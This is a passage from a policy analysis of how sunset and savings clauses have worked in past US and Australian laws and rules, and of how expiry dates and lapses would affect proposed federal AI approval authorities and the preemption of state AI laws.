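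Privacy advocates had pointed to the savings clause before the vote. In a one-page briefing, the Brennan Center told members that surveillance could lawfully continue until March 2027 and that they should not let fear push them into a renewal without reforms. The clause made it safer to vote no. If collection had been about to stop on 12 June, some members who opposed the short extension might have accepted it.

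The same arrangement had worked against the reformers in 2024, when the Biden administration obtained a new court approval shortly before the statute was due to expire. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained that surveillance could then continue even if Congress refused to renew the law. The weakness of this kind of savings clause is that its length depends on the date of the last court approval, so an administration can gain almost a year by seeking a new approval just before the statute expires.

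### Where Section 702 stands now

By 5 December 2026 the statute had been out of force for almost six months. The approvals that allow collection to continue expire on 17 March 2027. After that the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. To keep all of their 2025 targets, the agencies would need about 960 orders a day for a year, so most of the collection would have to stop or continue under some other authority. In June two Republican committee chairmen had urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

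The approaching date has revived the urgency that disappeared in July. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA have asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress begins in January, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act now because he expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. In mid-November, the bill's negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

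Reformers would rather wait. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter, signed by 26 other groups, against using the defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought a warrant requirement, told Sledge in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

The savings clause therefore delayed the pressure to negotiate and changed who would be negotiating. The agencies' supporters faced a Republican Congress in June but will face Democratic majorities in March. Section 702 could still be reformed, as the telephone-records power was, if Congress adds a warrant requirement.

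### Two lapses in the cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks. A company that shares a warning gets protection from antitrust and other lawsuits, and the public cannot use disclosure laws to obtain the information the company shared. Sharing is voluntary, so the law depends on companies' lawyers believing that the protection will hold.

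The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. The bill that reopened the government revived it six weeks later, on 12 November. It lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal ran to 30 September and applied retroactively to the previous autumn. The stopgap spending law that extended the chemical fees also extended the act to 11 December 2026.

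During the lapses, sharing could continue, but the protections did not cover new sharing. The Department of Homeland Security kept its automated warning platform running, as it had told Bloomberg Government it would (*Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses*, 2025). Experts had warned, according to The Cipher Brief, that sharing with the government could fall by as much as 80 per cent.

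Nothing on that scale seems to have happened. CNAS, a national security think tank, reports that sharing slowed. The security chief of an organization that exchanges threat information among health companies saw less willingness to share with the government, and software companies involved their lawyers more often. But in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, said he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Because these are impressions from people in the field rather than counts of the warnings companies sent, the size of the effect is unknown.

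Paul is again the main obstacle to a long renewal. He now chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law and says he will support a renewal only if it bars federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed renewing the law through fiscal year 2035, and Trump administration officials also want an extension without other changes. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes one.

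The law needs revision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that its definitions do not specifically cover AI or the control systems of dams and pipelines. The expiry date was meant to prompt such updates, but CNAS argues that fights over the deadline have crowded out debate about the law's content. CNAS wants Congress to make the core protections permanent or give them a much longer term. Daniel would accept a medium-length renewal of the current law to give legislators time to write a better one.

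Short extensions have kept the law in force, but each has also let Congress put off the revision. The easiest way to extend an expiring law is to copy its old text into a bill that has to pass anyway, which leaves no time to debate new definitions.

### The chemical-plant inspections

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme had no savings clause to soften its expiry. Since 2007 it had required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it for two years. Senator Rand Paul, who questioned whether it duplicated other federal programmes, blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the government's authority to run the programme ended on 28 July.

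Inspectors lost their power to enter sites and enforce security plans. Companies could no longer have the government check workers' names against its terrorist watchlist under the programme. The agency in charge offered voluntary advice instead. It had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third had found at least one security gap. At that rate, it would have carried out about 3,800 inspections over the next two years and found gaps in roughly 1,300. Congress had still not restored the programme after those two years.

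The chemical industry's main trade group wanted the programme restored, so industry opposition does not explain the lapse. One senator could block a bill that almost the whole House had supported because the Senate had left itself no time for its slower procedures.

The harm was also hard to see. A missed inspection leaves a weak fence or an unlocked gate in place, and nobody outside the plant notices unless someone exploits it. If an AI approval authority lapsed and developers could keep releasing models, the harm could be just as hard to see, because the models might appear to work normally while nobody checked them for dangerous abilities.

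### The Texas Plumbing Board

In 2019 the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners came up for renewal after a sunset review that criticized its slow licensing. A bill would have abolished the board and moved its work to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The House rejected the final version in the last days of the session, leaving the board and the plumbing licence law to expire on 1 September. Legislators had disagreed about which agency should license plumbers, but showed little sign of wanting to end licensing altogether.

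Plumbers called for a special session. Governor Greg Abbott instead issued an order on 13 June that extended the board until the end of May 2021. He used his emergency powers for Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier, and argued that the state needed licensed plumbers to rebuild. The board worked without interruption, and the legislature renewed it in 2021.

Abbott had called a special session to save the Medical Board in 2017, but the plumbers' board had to wait until the next regular session. The comparison is imperfect because most voters care more about doctors than plumbers. But the governor's order worked like a savings clause, so legislators did not need to return early. It also depended on a governor willing to stretch his powers under an earlier emergency to cover an unrelated problem.

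### What savings clauses do

These cases differ in how much of each power survived its expiry date and in how soon legislators acted.

| Power and date of expiry | What continued | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone records, 2015 | Existing investigations, but not bulk collection | After two days, with reforms |
| Business records, 2020 | Existing investigations | None after five years |
| Independent counsels, 1999 | Open investigations | None, by choice |
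| Section 702, June 2026 | All collection under existing approvals | None after almost six months |
| Cyber information sharing, 2025 | Sharing, without protection for new activity | After six weeks |
| Chemical-plant security, 2023 | Voluntary advice | None after two years |
| Texas Plumbing Board, 2019 | The whole board, under the governor's order | In 2021 |

Savings clauses limit the harm when a power expires. They let agencies keep collecting foreign intelligence during the 2026 lapse and let independent counsels finish cases that would otherwise have collapsed. The chemical inspections had no such clause and stopped at once.

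The clauses also weaken the pressure to renew. The clearest evidence is from Section 702, where members of Congress said they could wait because collection was continuing. They may have wanted a break from the subject anyway, but their urgency has returned as March approaches, which suggests that they are responding to the date when collection will stop.

Leaving out a savings clause does not guarantee quick action, however. Congress restored the telephone-records power in two days because many senators feared an intelligence failure, but it left chemical plants without inspections for years. Pressure to restore a power depends on whether the people who can pass or block a bill notice the loss and care about it. Without a savings clause, the public bears the full risk of a lapse until they act.

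## Expiry dates in AI bills and what a lapse would mean

Congress has not created an AI approval authority, so none can lapse yet. The federal government already influences when developers release their most advanced systems, known as frontier models, but it does so through an executive order, export controls and private negotiation. Several bills would replace these arrangements with a statute. The bills' time limits differ widely, and at least one bill leaves unclear what rule would apply by default after a lapse.

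### How the government clears models now

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and disclaimed any power to require a licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found the controls so complex that it suspended access for every customer.

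OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress.

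The administration reportedly finished its framework in August. It had still not published the document by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

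Congress never voted for this practice, and no expiry date requires it to vote now. A president can tighten, relax or drop the framework.

### A seven-year programme and a ban with no date

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting both duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

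The programme falls short of an approval authority, because a developer that took part and handed over its material could release a model even if the tests went badly. It is meant to gather evidence. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a plan for a permanent system of federal oversight, and update it every year.

The bill's last sentence ends the programme after seven years unless Congress renews it. The ban on deployment is in a separate section with no expiry date, so on a plain reading it would remain in force after the programme ended. But the ban requires developers to participate in the programme, which would no longer exist.

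A court could resolve this in at least three ways. It could hold that nobody can comply, so nobody may deploy a new frontier model. It could hold that the duty to participate ended with the programme, which would leave the ban without effect. Or it could treat companies that had taken part until the end as still compliant, which would shut out newcomers. These readings come from the bill's wording, not from its sponsors. The second seems most likely, since judges would probably hesitate to find that Congress had banned a whole class of products by letting a testing programme expire.

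The bill has a similar gap at the start, because the ban has no delayed start date but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. This suggests the drafters overlooked the problem and did not intend a total ban.

Under the first reading, developers would need the renewal bill to pass, but under the second they would only need to delay it. Until a court ruled on which reading was correct, each side might believe that a lapse would favour it, which would make a compromise on renewal harder to reach. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

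### Three years for almost everything

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act with much shorter time limits. It would have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed outside auditors, but would not have needed permission to release a model.

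*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the draft as turning the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. In return, the draft would have used preemption (a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject) to stop states from passing laws aimed at AI development. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

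According to Cato, the draft's provisions on CAISI, audits and preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus additional authority to charge fees. The draft would also have extended the cyber information-sharing law, which had already lapsed twice, to 2035.

Three years would have been a short trial. The audits were to start a year after enactment and run twice a year, so Congress would have seen about four rounds before the expiry date. Legislators would have had to begin work on a renewal after the first or second round.

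The draft pleased few people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, which studies AI law, said Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

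### The bills of July and December

Obernolte and Trahan then cut the draft down to its central parts. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the resulting FRONTIER Act, calls it still mainly a bill about visibility, but with "a big stick attached", namely the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists no expiry date for the July bill's new regulator or for its preemption clause. The time limits apply to individual orders. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could have renewed a final order only by making a new finding of risk. A developer could have demanded a hearing where the secretary had to justify the order, and could then have gone to court. Renewing an order would have been harder than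 continuing a national emergency, which a president does by yearly notice. But once an order expired, the developer would have been free to release the model.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support, and two rival bills have appeared. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it comes closest to creating a full approval authority. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

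Hashim and colleagues compare the three current bills and mention no expiry date in any of them. This is weak evidence that the bills are permanent, because a short comparison can easily leave out a one-sentence provision like the one that ends the Hawley–Blumenthal programme.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Time limit | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Take part in federal testing before deployment | Programme ends after 7 years; ban has no end date | No preemption clause |
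| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans and outside audits | 3 years for CAISI, audits and preemption | Displaced on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, audits and emergency orders | Orders end after 45 or 90 days | Displaced on three subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | None mentioned | Stronger laws remain |
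| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval before release | None mentioned | Stronger laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government testing and binding standards | None mentioned | Stronger laws remain |

Hashim objects to the SAFE AI Act's start dates, under which the emergency powers would apply almost immediately but most other measures would wait 18 months. If legislators added a three-year limit counted from enactment, as in the June draft, most of the act would be in force for only half that time.

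Getting AI bills to a House vote even once is proving difficult. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democratic victory in November may make the next Congress more willing to legislate, but an authority with a sunset clause would need a Congress willing to renew it every few years.

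### Preemption that outlasts the regulator

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a federal power to block unsafe models with preemption of state AI laws. Such a deal gives developers a single set of rules and the public a federal regulator, but the public loses its side if the regulator lapses and the preemption remains.

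Preemption is also easier to maintain than the regulator. It works without the money, staff and willing officials that a regulator needs, because a company facing a state rule can ask a court to strike it down under the federal statute. If Congress stopped funding the regulator, or let its fee authority expire, state rules would still be preempted to the same extent.

The June draft set the same three-year term for its preemption of state laws and for the federal requirements it copied from state laws, so both would have lapsed together if Congress did nothing. But Congress could have renewed the preemption alone. Developers would have had a good reason to ask for that, because the federal requirements would have expired while the state laws they were copied from still had no force.

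The July FRONTIER Act limited its preemption of state law to transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause targeted statutes such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If Congress had passed the bill and a later Congress had cut the new regulator's budget to almost nothing, state attorneys general could still have sued developers for breaking the federal rules, which would have reduced the harm. But no state could have strengthened those rules, and few federal officials would have been left to update them or license auditors.

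States could not fill the gap immediately even if preemption ended on the same day as the regulator. They would have to pass laws, write rules and hire people who understand frontier models, after years in which federal law had kept them out of the field.

The December bills avoid most of this danger by leaving stronger state laws in place. Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her congressional office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If the federal regulator lapsed, those state laws would still apply. But laws about transparency, audits and incident reports would be a poor substitute for a federal power to stop a release.

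### How quickly the rules would age

Supporters of expiry dates can argue that AI changes much faster than legislation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. If that pace held for three years, the length would double ten times, increasing by a factor of roughly 1,000. A three-year law could therefore begin and end under very different conditions.

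That thousandfold increase is a calculation rather than a forecast. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and progress on them may slow down or fail to carry over to other work. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If it were six months instead of 3.6, the increase over three years would be 64-fold. Over the seven years of the Hawley–Blumenthal programme, METR's rate would give a factor of about ten million. The longest tasks that models can now handle take a person about 27 hours, and at that rate they would grow to more than 100,000 years of full-time work, which is not a sensible basis for planning. A model that can handle a task a thousand times longer is also not necessarily a thousand times more dangerous.

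Even if AI progressed far more slowly, parts of an AI law would still go out of date. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts a model as deployed only when the developer gives someone outside the company access to it. By December 2026, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors also wanted tests before a company used a model internally. If Congress had passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a permanent law, it might have left out internal use for years. An expiry date would at least have given legislators an occasion to add it.

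The bills' thresholds could become outdated too. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte drew up for the U.S. House of Representatives, let an official raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the official could not have extended the bill's coverage to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

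But Congress can keep a regulator's rules current without ending the regulator. The July bill would have required the regulator to review its rules on safety plans at least once a year and its thresholds at least every two years, and to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. At METR's rate, even a yearly review would come after more than three doublings, so a vote in Congress every three years is much too slow to keep test methods up to date. Such a vote is better suited to questions that change slowly, such as who may stop a release and how much evidence they need. The speed of AI progress is therefore a better argument for giving a regulator flexible powers than for ending those powers on a fixed date.

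### Who would bargain over renewal

The industry that would bargain over renewal is small and rich. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing frontier models. The July FRONTIER Act reserved its heaviest duties for companies that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A company at that spending threshold spends about $9 million a day on AI. Spending several million dollars on lobbying to shorten its safety reviews by a month would use less than one day's development budget.

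Leading developers already write their own proposals. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. He also fears that passing a weak bill would forestall a stronger one. An expiry date would reduce that risk, because Congress would have to return to the subject.

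OpenAI has proposed that CAISI evaluate models before release but have no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI, even if the law had no expiry date. The EPA's old 90-day limit similarly let chemicals onto the market when the agency didn't act in time.

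Developers would face organized opponents. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of state powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Common Cause, which popularized sunset laws in the 1970s, also signed it, but the signatories did not ask for an expiry date.

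Campaigners had the momentum in late 2026. The leading House draft in June would have displaced many state laws, but by December all three main bills left stronger state laws in place. A renewal vote now might well strengthen a regulator, but if Congress passed a three-year law in 2027, the members elected in 2028 would handle much of the renewal. Hashim and colleagues cite research by Irwin, who expects AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed that of the 2026 midterms.

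### What each side says about duration

Not all opponents of licensing favour short terms. Cato praises the June draft for avoiding heavy checks before release, and worries that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture. But perhaps its greatest concern is that most of the draft's structure would wind down after three years, which would expose the system to "the whims of volatile political winds". Cato wants companies to know the rules in advance, and it thinks the sudden controls on Anthropic's models showed the problem with leaving the rules to officials' discretion.

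A bill can also limit how long states lose their power to regulate AI. Ball's (2025) model bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, proposed a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI rules. If Congress does nothing before such a limit expires, the states regain their powers, whereas the expiry of a regulator removes federal powers.

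Among supporters of compulsory testing, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a seven-year programme to help Congress design something permanent. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", and its sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a particular model to be temporary, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It does not ask for the underlying law to expire.

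None of them argues that a fixed end date would make an approval authority work harder or explain itself better, although that is the usual case for sunset clauses.

### What could happen during a lapse

If a statutory authority lapsed, the United States might return to something like the practice of 2026, in which a president could use export controls and private requests to hold back a model. A president who preferred that freedom would lose little by letting the authority expire and so, as in the earlier bargaining example, could ask for a lot in return for signing a renewal. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit on presidents would have ended if the act had lapsed.

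Some developers might support renewal to avoid this. Others might expect a friendly administration to clear their models quickly or hold back a competitor's. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could do that under the present system.

A lapse could also allow a dangerous model to be released irreversibly. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it later, as Anthropic did in June. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model without its help. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing weights as deployment, but renewing the law after a lapse could not recall the copies. A short lapse is therefore more dangerous here than it was for most of the powers that Congress has let expire. A six-week lapse in legal protection for sharing cyber warnings seems to have done little lasting harm, but a developer could publish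 a model's weights in a day.

Shorter terms would create more of these openings. Suppose that each expiry date brings a 10 per cent chance of a lapse, and each lapse a 5 per cent chance that a developer publishes a model the authority would have refused, so that the risk is 0.5 per cent per expiry date. Over 21 years, an authority with three-year terms would reach seven expiry dates and face a total risk of about 3.4 per cent. With seven-year terms, it would reach three and face a risk of about 1.5 per cent. The 10 and 5 per cent figures are invented, and the real chances would depend on whether the ban on unapproved releases survived the lapse and on how many developers were willing to publish their weights.

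A permanent authority would avoid those lapses, but if the industry had captured it, it might approve the dangerous model itself.

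## Ways to keep the review and reduce the leverage

A legislature has options between an AI approval authority that disappears on a set date and one that nobody ever reconsiders. It can put the expiry date on only part of the authority, decide what happens once the date passes, and control how a renewal reaches a vote. Each choice changes what supporters and opponents can threaten each other with.

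### What expires

If the whole authority is due to expire, legislators have to reconsider everything at once, including whether it should exist. This kind of expiry removed Texas's home-building regulator after bills to abolish it had stalled. Full expiry also gives opponents the most leverage, since they can endanger all of the authority's powers by blocking one bill.

Less is at stake if only one power expires. Congress tried out independent counsels under a temporary law without endangering the Justice Department. An AI law could create a permanent authority but give a five-year term to its power over models that developers use only inside their own companies. Legislators might accept a disputed power more readily as a trial. But they are likely to attach the expiry date to the most disputed power, which may be the power to refuse approval. Without that power, the authority could only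 give advice.

Congress could instead let only the fee authority expire, as it does for drug and chemical reviews. Companies that want quick decisions would then have a reason to support renewal. But a lapse would let untested models through if developers could go ahead after a missed deadline, as OpenAI has proposed. If developers had to wait for a decision, a lapse would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

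If its rules expired every few years, the authority would have to reissue its testing standards, but the legislature would not have to vote. The United States and Australia have both tried this.

### Energy rules under Executive Order 14270

In April 2025 President Trump ordered energy regulators to put expiry dates on their rules. Under the order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, an existing rule expires a year after the agency's sunset rule takes effect, and a new rule must have an expiry date no more than five years away. Before a rule expires, the agency must ask the public about the rule's costs and benefits. It may then extend the rule as many times as it thinks appropriate, by up to five years each time.

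The order favours lighter regulation. The White House budget director can exempt a new rule from expiry if its overall effect is deregulatory, so a rule that loosens a requirement can be permanent, while the agency has to keep renewing the requirement to stop it from expiring.

It also exempts "regulatory permitting regimes authorized by statute". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, took this to include its standards for licence holders and applicants. The commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) concludes that the "vast majority" of its regulations fall outside the order, for this and other reasons. If Congress created an AI approval authority and a similar order applied to it, most of the authority's rules would probably be exempt too.

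The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas markets, set expiry dates for 53 provisions that it considered outdated, seldom used or duplicative. According to its *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled "Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy"* (2025), one had mattered only between 2003 and 2005, and 17 dealt with parts of a gas law that Congress had repealed. After one adverse comment, the commission removed the expiry date from a provision on voluntary standards for electricity grids. The other 52 were due to expire on 5 December 2026 unless the commission extended them.

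The Department of Energy met more resistance to its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May. The rule would have set expiration dates for 21 parts of the department's regulations, including those on research misconduct and the choice of sites for nuclear waste. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew it on 9 July after adverse comments. One commenter objected that the regulations would expire even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. An identical proposal is still pending.

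None of the three agencies had a sunset rule in force by the order's deadline of 30 September 2025. No court appears to have ruled on any of their sunset rules.

### The aircraft rule

Most of the provisions given expiry dates were obsolete, so they are a poor test of whether expiry makes an agency rethink rules that matter. A better test is a 2009 nuclear safety rule that requires applicants to assess whether a new reactor design would keep its core cool or its containment intact if a large airliner hit it.

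The Nuclear Regulatory Commission included this rule in its December 2025 list, although it accepted that the rule was part of its permitting regime and so outside the order. Six submissions, two from state agencies, raised objections serious enough for the commission to withdraw the rule's expiry date in January. In April the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) answered the objections and set the rule to expire on 8 April 2027 unless the commission extends it.

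The commission argued that the rule had never been necessary for adequate protection of the public, that newer rules cover some of the same hazards, and that airports and cockpits are now more secure. Critics replied that one of the newer rules covers disaster response, not reactor design. The commission accepted that the two rules had "slightly different objectives" but did not change its mind. Jeremy Groom, a senior official there, told Nuclear News that with many companies now proposing reactors, the rule's cumulative cost outweighed the extra safety (*NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*, 2026).

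The commission may be right about aircraft. However, in 2009 it quantified the rule's costs but not its benefits, and a later reviewer who compares a known cost with an unmeasured benefit will tend to decide against protection from rare disasters. An AI authority's most important rules would have the same problem. Because the rule has an expiry date, the commission can also now end it by doing nothing, after one more round of public comment.

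### The Health and Human Services rule

The Department of Health and Human Services attempted something much larger with a rule it issued on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. Under the rule, most of the department's regulations would expire unless it assessed them every ten years. It gave itself five years to assess those already more than ten years old.

According to the Department of Health and Human Services (2022), it had a backlog of about 12,400 sections of regulations that were over ten years old, out of 18,000 in total. It had expected an assessment to take 3 to 10 hours but later raised the estimate to 40 to 100. The department could extend a regulation only once, by up to a year, and the rule made no exception for a pandemic or other emergency.

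Many organizations that the department regulates wanted to keep their regulations. According to Healthcare Finance News, the American Hospital Association warned that rules could disappear by accident, with serious consequences for patients. A California county and several other groups sued in March 2021. The department, by then under President Biden, postponed the rule and withdrew it in May 2022, before it took effect.

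The department had come to believe that automatic expiry was unlawful, because an agency must consider the facts behind a regulation before eliminating it. The new administration also disliked the policy. The lawsuit was on hold, so no court had ruled on the department's legal view. The energy regulators have partly answered the legal objection by giving a reason for each provision they chose.

An AI approval authority would have far fewer rules to assess. If it had 30 and each took 100 hours, the reviews would take 3,000 hours every two years, less than one full-time job. Rewriting a testing standard would take much longer, but the authority could probably manage the reviews with enough staff. But a government that wanted weaker regulation could end the rules by cutting that staff.

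### Australia's ten-year limit

Under a 2003 law, many of the Australian national government's legislative instruments, the rules that ministers and agencies make under powers from Parliament, expire automatically after ten years. Four Australian states had tried automatic expiry earlier, starting in the 1980s (Argument, *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?*).

The attorney-general must give both houses of parliament a list of the instruments due to expire on a given date, up to 18 months ahead (Federal Register of Legislation, *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*). Parliament can pass a resolution to keep an instrument in force (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018). Under certain conditions, the attorney-general can defer expiry by up to two years (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments*, 2025). The American health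 department's rule did not provide for an advance list or such a long deferral.

Agencies can still miss the date. The law firm Maddocks warns that if an agency replaces an instrument late, backdating the new one cannot fully close the legal gap. The government recommends presenting a replacement to Parliament at least 30 sitting days before expiry, which can take a long time if there is a recess or an election. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells officials to take particular care with instruments that support other rules or deal with criminal offences. If an AI testing standard expired, the penalties for breaking it might become unenforceable.

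Ten years is too long for a standard that describes how to test frontier models. A two-year term would fit the technology better, but if the authority gave 18 months of warning, as Australia does, it would have to list a standard for expiry only six months after adopting it.

### The term and the election calendar

With a longer term, legislators have more evidence to review and fewer chances to let an authority lapse by accident, but they may take longer to correct a mistake. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, and Texas usually gives its agencies 12 years.

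The length of the term also determines whether renewals coincide with elections. Federal elections fall in even-numbered years. If Congress created an authority in 2027 with a five-year term, it would expire in 2032, a presidential election year, and then in 2037 and 2042. With a six-year term it would expire in 2033, 2039 and 2045, always between elections. An expiry date of 30 September would then give a new Congress almost nine months to work on renewal. If the authority expired in December of an election year, some of the members deciding on renewal could already have lost their seats.

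Hamilton wanted voters to punish legislators who renewed a dangerous power, so he would have disliked the gap between the vote and the election. A member who weakened the authority in September 2033 would not face voters for more than 13 months. An approaching election may also discourage legislators from granting an industry's requests. In 2026, as the midterms approached, Congress extended the chemical fees and postponed the industry's amendments.

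### When the date passes

A lapse need not immediately end the ban on unapproved models or halt every release. The law could give the authority a year to wind up, as Texas does, and a savings clause could keep its earlier approvals valid for longer. The law should fix how long they stay valid, so that no administration can extend the period by timing an approval shortly before the lapse, as Section 702 allowed.

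A short automatic extension goes further and keeps the whole law in force. Muskie's 1978 bill offered spending programmes a similar extra year. An extension would prevent an accident like the lapse of the Texas plumbing board, but legislators who know they have another year may not start bargaining until that year is nearly over.

A drafter could limit the extension to cases where a chamber failed to vote on renewal. If both chambers voted and either rejected renewal, the authority would end. Opponents would then have to win a recorded vote to close the authority, and could not just keep the bill off the floor. The law would have to allow only one extension per term, because supporters could otherwise use the same tactic to avoid a vote forever.

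### The reviewer and the guaranteed vote

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote the aircraft rule, reviewed it and judged the objections to its decision. Self-review is cheap and uses people who know the subject, but a captured agency is unlikely to report its own capture. Texas's legislators are independent of the agencies they review but depend on campaign donors. Inspectors general, whom Manns prefers for federal rules, don't need campaign money, but few of their staff could judge whether a test of a frontier model was sound.

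Many people with that skill have worked for AI developers or hope to. An AI law could adapt the Texas ban on public members with ties to a regulated business by requiring a gap of, say, two years between working for a developer and reviewing the authority. A stricter ban might leave nobody qualified to do the review.

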